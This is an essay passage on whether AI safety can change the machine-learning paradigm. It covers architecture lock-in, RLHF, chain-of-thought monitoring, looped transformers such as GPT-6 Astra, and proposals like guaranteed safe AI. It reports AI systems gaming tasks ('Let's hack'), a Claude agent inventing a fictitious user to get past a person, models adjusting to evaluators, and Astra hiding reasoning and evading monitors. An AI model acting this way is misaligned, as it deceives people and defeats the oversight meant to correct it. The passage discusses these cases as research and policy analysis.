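Each row of Q, K and V belongs to one token, and d is the length of a key. The first multiplication gives every pair of tokens a score. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the second multiplication uses those weights to mix the values. During training, a GPU can do this for every token in a text at once. Older recurrent networks had to process tokens one at a time, which left much of the chip idle.

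Engineers then wrote software for the design that worked. In 2019 Megatron-LM gave them a practical way to split a transformer's matrices across many GPUs. Two years later Nvidia ran training steps for a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 3,072 chips, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Anyone who trains a transformer today benefits from this work and can hire people who know the tools. Developers of a rival design have to write their own low-level code or adapt their design to the chips. For example, the second version of Mamba, a rival from 2023, gave up a little flexibility to train faster on existing hardware, according to *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, a survey of alternatives to the transformer by Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025).

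Good results bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Researchers with a rival design rarely have that much money, so they test it on small models. The survey's benchmark table includes many rival models with around a billion parameters, but the only ones between 14 and 70 billion are hybrids that keep some form of attention.

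Tests of small models don't settle much, and an executive could use them to justify either staying with transformers or leaving them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best small rival to transformers in the table scored 48.0%. Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both transformers of roughly similar size, scored 32.1% and 60.9%. The gap of nearly 29 points between those two is presumably due to how their developers trained them.

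The present ML paradigm benefits from something like the increasing returns in Arthur's model, but a company with enough chips can break the feedback loop by testing a rival paradigm at full scale.

### What the leading models are made of

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has done this with a partial departure from the transformer. In 2025 it published Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, and in July 2026 it released Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially the same design scaled up to 2.8 trillion parameters.

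Kimi Linear has three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Full attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A linear layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token, so doubling the length only doubles the work. Kimi Linear therefore makes a quarter as many token-to-token comparisons as it would if every layer used full attention.

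State-space models, which researchers adapted from control theory, also carry a fixed-size summary. According to Fichtl and colleagues, Jamba, a hybrid of state-space and transformer layers, needs 4 GB to store its record of a 256,000-token text, while a comparable model needs 32 GB.

Developers keep some full attention because a summary of fixed size cannot hold unlimited detail. A model that relies on such a summary may be unable to repeat a phone number from early in a long document, whereas attention can look it up. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) gave a more general, theoretical argument. It proved that no method faster than full attention could accurately judge which documents in a set are similar, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. OpenAI's AI refuted that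 conjecture in October 2026, so the paper's conclusion may still be true but no longer has a proof.

The other big change, mixture of experts, has spread further. In a standard transformer, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), so about 4% of its parameters are active. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters that uses 8 of 384 experts, which also makes about 4% of its parameters active. By 2026 this was the usual design for large models, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it does not depend on full attention.

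Moonshot had ordinary commercial motives. Raschka explains most of K3's new components as ways to run the model more cheaply. Another component adds about 4% to the cost of training, but Moonshot included it because it improved the results.

Hybrid models, which mix full attention with forms that need less compute, have risen quickly in the rankings. In an October 2025 survey, Fichtl and colleagues found no model known to use an alternative architecture in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on competing answers. By May 2026, hybrids had reached the top five for web development and the top 20 for text. The same survey, however, predicts that full attention will remain central to the best models.

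Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about the design of their strongest models, so outsiders can't say how many are hybrids. But a hybrid can evidently get within about three months of the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on K3 and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that it was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026.

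None of this changes the learning method. As far as is known, every leading model is a neural network trained by gradient descent. All 102 designs in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* learn this way, including the hybrids and a recurrent network called xLSTM, although a catalogue of language models is unlikely to include anything else.

### Who drove the earlier shifts

Deep learning displaced other learning methods after 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, trained on two GPUs, in a contest to label ImageNet photographs. Its five best guesses left out the right label 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Most other teams switched to neural networks within about two years.

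Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. They wanted better translation with less training time, and they got both by abandoning the recurrent network's word-by-word processing. OpenAI and Google both built language models on the transformer in 2018, and within a few years it was the default architecture for language.

The latest shift changed the training objective and the form of reasoning. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026), and the other leading companies soon had theirs. Moonshot has since shown how much reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing its base. To make K3.1 Pro, it kept K3's base and spent far more on reinforcement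 learning. The model's score on one widely used index rose from about 44 to 55 in 99 days, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

Concern about safety drove none of these three shifts. Any gain in safety was a side effect, as it had been with Java. OpenAI did mention that readable reasoning might help people monitor o1, but it led its announcement with results in mathematics, programming and science.

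Each new method won by doing visibly better on tests that researchers already cared about. Competitors could see the gain and copy the method, as they did with reasoning within four months. A safer method that was only as capable as the old one would have no such gain to attract them. Rust's advocates faced the same problem and addressed it by also offering speed and better tools.

### Why a model is easier to replace than C

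Moonshot replaced its main model four times in under 14 months. The first four dates below come from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of AI-written text:

| Model | Release | Days since the last | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (September version) | September 4, 2025 | – | 1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 145 | 1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 83 | 1 trillion |
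| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 87 | 2.8 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 99 | 2.8 trillion |

The number of parameters changed only once, which is a rough sign that there was only one new base model. Companies can therefore change the architecture less often than they release models, perhaps once a year, though this is still far more often than anyone rewrites an operating system.

Customers have little to rewrite when they switch models, because an application sends text to the model and gets text back. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page explains how to run the model behind an interface compatible with OpenAI's. A customer who already uses that interface can switch by changing little more than an address and a name, without knowing the model's architecture, although careful customers will test their prompts again. Researchers have also begun to convert trained transformers into other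 architectures without starting from scratch, which Fichtl and colleagues expect to make switching cheaper for developers.

A campaign would also have fewer people to persuade. Rust's advocates had to deal with hundreds of companies and maintainers to get the language into Linux, while only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading AI model. In this respect, those companies resemble Google with Android.

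Google could make Android's programmers learn Rust without worrying that phone buyers would leave, but an AI company that adopted a safer but weaker method could lose customers quickly because they can easily switch. If the new method set the company back by more than about three months, its best model would be worse than one anyone can download. The ease of switching removes the kind of lock-in that protects C, but it creates competitive pressure to keep the present method.

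### What $895 billion of commitments could still run

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing in November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure. This is a bet that demand for computing will keep growing. It is less of a bet on transformers than it seems, because another paradigm could use much of what the money buys. Here is a rough assessment, based on the kind of calculation each method needs:

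| New method | Buildings, power and cooling | Present AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid attention, as in K3 | Usable | Usable, with new low-level code |
| Text diffusion | Usable | Usable |
| Capsule networks | Usable | Usable but slow |
| Decision trees or logical rules | Usable, if the method needs that much computing | Mostly a poor fit |

New low-level code can make an architecture run much faster. Moonshot reports that its code for K3's linear attention reads input 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast on one Nvidia chip as the open-source version it replaced. A rival architecture that seems half as fast as a transformer may therefore just need a few good programmers to improve its code.

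Text diffusion starts with blank or scrambled text and refines all of it over several steps. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could cause developers to neglect it. That seems too pessimistic, since most text diffusion models are transformers and work on many tokens at once, which suits a GPU. The warning applies better to decision trees. Each input takes its own path through a tree, so a chip that works best when it repeats the same calculation thousands of times is of little help.

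Chips also go out of date within several years, and their buyers then choose again, but designers have to guess early what those buyers will want. According to Hooker, a chip takes two to three years to develop and makes financial sense only if people use it for more than three years after that. A company that began a design today would need to believe that the method its chip is built for would still be popular in about 2032, so matrix multiplication is the safe guess.

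The commitments probably hold the paradigm in place more through the company's finances than through its hardware. A company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars has to keep its revenue growing, which would be hard to do with a year of weaker models while it learned a new method. It would also have reasons both to welcome and to resist a method that needed much less computing.

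### How much time is left

METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models lowers the central estimate to 1.4.

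Android's developers needed about six years, from the time their priorities changed, to write more new Rust than C++. Suppose that advocates of a safer paradigm had expected to have six years before AI reached some worrying level of ability. At a faster but steady rate, they would have less:

| Rate of progress, compared with 2024–25 | Time for six years' progress |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.6 years |
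| 1.4 times | 4.3 years |
| 1.9 times | 3.2 years |
| 3 times | 2.0 years |

These figures depend on a measurement of one company's models on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. The assumption of a steady rate may understate future progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's own help with research and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

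AI agents could also make a new paradigm cheaper to develop. They can write low-level code for an unfamiliar design, much as Claude translated Bun in 11 days, and run many small tests of it. But the companies with the most chips can use the same agents to improve transformers, and they have more reason to do so.

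## What AI safety researchers have changed within the present paradigm

Safety researchers drove none of the last three big shifts in machine learning, but some of them developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies now use to train nearly every AI assistant. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It changes the training objective but not the architecture, so companies can use it on models they already have, much as Fil-C works on existing C programs.

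More recently, safety researchers have tried to stop companies from giving up models that do much of their reasoning in text people can read. This is a useful feature of the present paradigm that a cheaper design might lack.

### How human feedback trains a model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train a system using people's judgements of which of two short clips looks closer to the goal. This is useful when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, a programmer would struggle to score every movement of a simulated robot learning to do a backflip, but anyone can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

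The system produces pairs of clips, or pairs of answers if it is a language model, and a person picks the better one in each pair. A separate neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score, r, that would explain the person's choices. *B-Pref* (2021) gives the formula, which is a version of one that statisticians have used since the 1950s. For two answers, A and B, it is:

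```
P(person prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
```

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. The reward model's error is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picks B. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model to reduce the total error over thousands of comparisons. A clip's score, r, is the sum of the scores for each step in it.

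Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model to earn higher scores. The reward model stands in for the person, so it can grade far more answers than anyone has time to read. But it only approximates what people like, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that it overrates. With language models, developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point:

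```
training score = r(answer) − β × ln(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer))
```

P_old is the probability that the model would have given this answer before the training, P_new is the probability now, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses about 0.3 points.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The 2017 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach it a new behaviour such as the backflip. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, was one of six authors.

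*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to continue text and might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI trained it on example answers written by people, then on people's comparisons of answers, and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Many of the raters had also supplied the training comparisons, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned their taste. But raters who had not taken part in the training had similar preferences.

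Safety measures often carry an alignment tax, the extra expense or lost capability a developer accepts for a safer system. InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. For customers the tax was negative, because a much smaller and cheaper model gave answers they liked better.

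ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out in November 2022. Within about a year, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had assistants trained on human preferences. RLHF took about five and a half years to go from a research paper to mass use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls it "key to training early AI assistants" (Pachocki, 2026, in *An Alien Mind*). He adds that AI models now do most of the grading, by comparing behaviour with a written set of principles.

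### Whether companies would have adopted it anyway

In a January 2023 LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano wrote that he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 because he thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI involved people evaluating what it did. The companies that adopted it mostly wanted a better product. RLHF served both aims, which is why it spread so easily. Its developers also worked inside the companies that trained the models, so they avoided the long campaign that Rust's advocates faced.

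RLHF would probably have spread without safety researchers. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post pointed out that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3 succeed. The team would have tried human feedback or something equally good. Researchers had also trained systems on people's preferences before 2017. Safety researchers probably made RLHF available sooner, which still counts as steering, but nobody has shown how much sooner.

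Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF. If so, similar assistants would have existed without RLHF, and RLHF's developers deserve less credit for making assistants helpful and less blame for what followed.

### The charge that it sped up AI

Some safety researchers think RLHF did more harm than good. One critic quoted Christiano's claim about imitation in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and found it baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, which the critic attributed mostly to RLHF. The critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

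The $10 billion figure is a guess with no calculation behind it. The critic also called RLHF approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, but ChatGPT also had a newer base model and a free website anyone could use. Still, a model that follows instructions is much easier to sell than one that continues text, so RLHF very likely brought in money sooner.

Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, and that withholding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden jump. But he also wrote that researchers should solve real alignment problems and not assume that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

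A 2022 LessWrong discussion, *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position*, gets closer to the underlying disagreement. One participant asked whether it would be better to have ten years to work on safety, with the paradigm that matters visible only in the last two, or six years with it visible throughout. Suppose a year spent without knowing the paradigm is worth some fraction v of a year spent knowing it:

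```
Ten years:  8v + 2
Six years:  6
Equal when: v = 0.5
```

The six years are the better choice if early, speculative safety research is worth less than half as much as research on real systems. The LessWrong commenter who complained in 2018 that most safety work would become obsolete would presumably have chosen them. Another participant in the 2022 discussion objected that useful safety work was already possible, and that faster capabilities research would only leave less time for that work unless the speedup also made later progress more gradual.

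### Models that learn to please the grader

A weakness of RLHF came up in the same discussion. People can reward only answers that look good to them, so with enough training, a model may give answers that look good but are wrong. Someone replied that this argument proves too much, since people also reward each other for seeming friendly, yet some people really are friendly.

Christiano has become more worried. In November 2026 he gave a series of lectures in Toronto, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, and said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Hinton regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for getting a high score and does not teach it to want to help. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent, under evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, that invented a second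 user to support its request when a person stood in the way of its task. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said models can recognise a test and are already adjusting to what they believe the evaluator wants.

Christiano still expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Safe Rust rules out stale session pointers, whereas RLHF only makes bad behaviour less common in the situations that graders check. A safety method can therefore become dominant and still leave most of the original problem unsolved.

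### Why models reason in readable text

A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. Later tokens can use the intermediate results of earlier ones, but only at higher layers. The model can return a result to the bottom of the stack only by writing it as a token and reading it in again. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 steps in a row without writing a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write out intermediate results, which researchers call the chain of thought.

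People can usually read a model's reasoning notes because the model learned to write from human text. Developers use automated monitors to read these notes and flag anything suspicious. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. However, a model can do easy tasks without the notes, and it may leave out part of its reasoning when it writes them. Nobody designed transformers to make their reasoning readable, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) calls this benefit luck.

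A looped transformer needs fewer notes. It sends its intermediate vectors, which are long lists of numbers, through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. A model could in principle do all its reasoning this way and write only the answer. Here is what each design would mean for a model with 100 layers:

| Design | Longest run of steps between written tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 |
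| Half of the layers run three times | 50 + 3 × 50 = 200 |
| 1,000 passes through all the layers, with nothing written | 100,000 |

Researchers often call reasoning in vectors "neuralese".

### What the 2025 position paper asked for

In July 2025, 41 researchers, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, asked developers to find good ways to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They also asked developers tempted by an architecture without readable reasoning to consider whether to proceed, and to explain the decision if they release the model.

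The researchers did not ask anyone to rule out such architectures, and they warned that a firm promise to protect the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods. For example, rewarding good reasoning directly might make a model safer, but it might also teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good. Their request was similar in form to the security agencies' call for memory-safety roadmaps, which also relied on companies to measure and explain themselves.

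It did lead to some measurement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed scoring a model's written reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Any capable language model can do the scoring, so the cost is low.

Beyond measurement, OpenAI has tried since its earliest reasoning model not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users mainly to protect this policy, because users might otherwise have created pressure to make the reasoning look respectable. Hiding it also made the model harder for competitors to copy. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, the reporting that the 2025 paper requested becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office,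 according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. A developer can follow all these practices and still choose an architecture whose reasoning is harder to read.

### The price of staying readable

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold 160,000 bits. Most of that capacity is probably wasted, but a model that has to put every intermediate result into words will lose some information.

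*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings held for the largest models, a company that refused to use loops would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same result. That would be a large alignment tax in an industry where a few months' delay can put a company behind a free competitor, and RLHF's developers never had to ask companies to accept a comparable one.

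On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used loops in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released two days later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

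Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, replied that OpenAI had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible. He said that Astra's depth, the number of steps it can take before writing something down, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). That would put it near the second row of the table, so it would still have to write down most of a long argument.

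As far as is known, the leading models of late 2026 still did most of their extended reasoning in text, though Astra was a partial exception. Outsiders can't rule out loops in Anthropic's or Google's models.

### Whether the loops made Astra harder to monitor

OpenAI's own tests found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and sometimes escaped the company's monitors when testers told it to try. It also says Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Better training could well explain this, but if the flags came from monitors that read the reasoning, a model that revealed less in its reasoning would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6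 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Pachocki attributes the decline to three causes other than the loops. Models now mix private reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They have become better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing anything. He has a stake in this explanation, and outsiders can't test it, because Sol and Astra presumably differ in many ways besides the loops. But all three are plausible, and the 2025 paper had predicted similar causes. If he is right, a ban on loops would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not prevent it.

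Safety researchers also disagree about what such a ban should cover. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues for a simple rule that a model may feed its results back to itself only in natural language, rather than a limit on the number of steps it can take between written tokens. A participant in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* sees no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one of the same depth. On this view, running half the layers three times, as in the example above, would be no worse than a plain stack of 200 layers.

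A criterion that is easy to state may not match the danger closely, as in Klabnik's dispute over memory safety and undefined behaviour. A ban on loops would be easy to understand, but it would allow an ordinary transformer with 1,000 layers, which could hide far more reasoning than a lightly looped one. A limit on depth fits the danger better, but companies would have to agree on a number and disclose their designs. Pachocki's assurance about Astra shows the difficulty, because OpenAI has never published the depth of GPT-4.

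### Agreements between competitors

A shared rule would spread the burden of keeping AI reasoning readable across developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

Many people inside the companies see a need to coordinate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" automated AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing that research together. The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. *What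 AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down together, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies in federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman had said companies did not need to wait for one (Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

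The plaintiffs object to what the complaint calls "collective restraint", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. A lawsuit is only an allegation, and public statements of support fall well short of a contract. But the plaintiffs' reasoning would apply even more directly to a joint promise to avoid looped transformers, because the companies would be agreeing to withhold a cheaper product. A company that keeps its own models readable without such an agreement avoids this legal risk but bears the whole cost itself.

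Government approval would remove much of the risk, but President Trump has rejected calls for AI regulation. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists his opposition, foreign competition and the companies' need for profit as obstacles to slowing down.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks. After training any model that advances the state of the art, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days (InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026)). Some users were hostile, and one hoped that Google would crush the company. The 14-day wait delays Anthropic once per model, whereas a company that gave up a cheaper architecture would spend more every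 time a customer used the product.

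## Proposals to replace the present ML paradigm

Human feedback and monitored reasoning both keep the existing learning method. Some researchers doubt that such additions can make today's neural networks safe enough and have proposed building AI differently. They disagree about how much of the present paradigm would have to be replaced.

### What "not writing in C" means for AI

In 2022, two participants in an online discussion of AI safety tried to work out what the AI equivalent of "not writing in C" would be. One said it was not building artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do). This participant would have welcomed a very long delay but didn't consider it a serious option, so they hoped that several imperfect layers of protection might together be enough.

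The other participant said that the equivalent was not using machine learning. Compilers and operating systems add protections to C programs that stop some attacks, but this participant doubted that similar protections would hold against an AI that searched hard for ways around them. AI developers do have one advantage over people who defend C programs, because they choose what to build and can leave out the parts that would let a system work against its own training.

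The second answer is closer to the memory-safety case, because C's opponents still wanted operating systems and browsers. It is also more radical than any of the leading proposals, which all still use neural networks somewhere.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors argue that testing can't establish that a powerful system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They would instead require a mathematical guarantee, which needs three components:

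- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

Suppose an AI schedules the generators on a power grid. The world model would contain the equations for the flow of electricity and a range for tomorrow's demand, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million. The AI would submit a schedule with a proof that it stays within the limit, and the grid would use the schedule only if the verifier accepted the proof. Nobody would need to understand the AI, just as Rust's compiler can check a program without relying on the programmer's care.

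The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably satisfies the specification for n steps will satisfy it in reality with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

| Chance of an error per step | Guarantee for 100 steps | Guarantee for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
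| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This last reply is the weakest because it suggests only that an accurate model could exist inside the AI, while the verifier needs one that people can inspect. They concede that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity.

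The proposed solution for human behaviour is to list everything a person might do and require the plan to be safe in every case. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but the longer the list, the fewer plans will meet this requirement.

Specifications are also hard to write. Engineers routinely write them for aircraft controllers, but specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. The paper grades specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context and which nobody is close to achieving.

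The paper predicts that guaranteed safe systems could remain competitive with others. Its lead author, David Dalrymple, has since described a strict version of the idea in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview. It would keep a superintelligence in a sealed system and give it only problems with a single correct answer. If the system had to design a mask, perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules would leave only one acceptable design, so it couldn't hide a message in its choice. Dalrymple estimates that tasks like this generate only 5 to 12% of GDP. A company that limited itself to them would leave most of the market to its competitors.

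### How ARIA's programme changed course

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded work on guaranteed safe AI through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed. ARIA (2024) divided the programme into three parts, for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

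ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, and had paid teams to prepare full proposals in a first phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that he would probably have selected none of the proposals. He expected ordinary leading models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began. ARIA cancelled the selection and moved the money to the mathematical tools.

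ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for applications such as energy networks. Its *Safeguarded AI* page says that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper does little good if people can get an equally powerful model without one. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director when he became an adviser, set out the new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become "less likely", and that the programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

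ARIA's programme now concentrates on software. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove that important software and hardware is secure, including code on millions of Android devices. A DARPA project set a good precedent, producing verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. ARIA's programme began as an attempt to change how people deploy AI, but this shift has moved it closer to the work of Rust's advocates.

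ARIA changed course because the present paradigm improved too quickly and the political half of the plan failed, not because the mathematics had failed. Dalrymple had assumed that governments would make everyone with enough computing power use his method or an equivalent. He no longer thinks they will, partly because of China's effort to make its own advanced chips. He also says the method would have had to be ready by now to work as a strategy for avoiding dangerous superintelligence.

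The programme is due to end in late 2027, when Dalrymple expects the first useful tools for building world models. It has mostly funded theory so far, so there is no guaranteed safe system to compare with the leading models. CeSIA's *ASI Safety*, a chapter of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, describes this and similar plans as far from complete, and notes that they accept a higher alignment tax than most safety research does and would need international cooperation. Unlike the Pentagon with Ada, ARIA has never been able to require anyone to use the result.

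### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, is most worried about agents, AI systems that plan and act on their own to pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict what happens in the world but have no goals. Researchers at his non-profit, LawZero, argue that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world should turn out.

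Scientists could use such a system in their research, or developers could use it to control agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), Scientist AI would control an agent by estimating the probability that the agent's next action would be harmful and blocking the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

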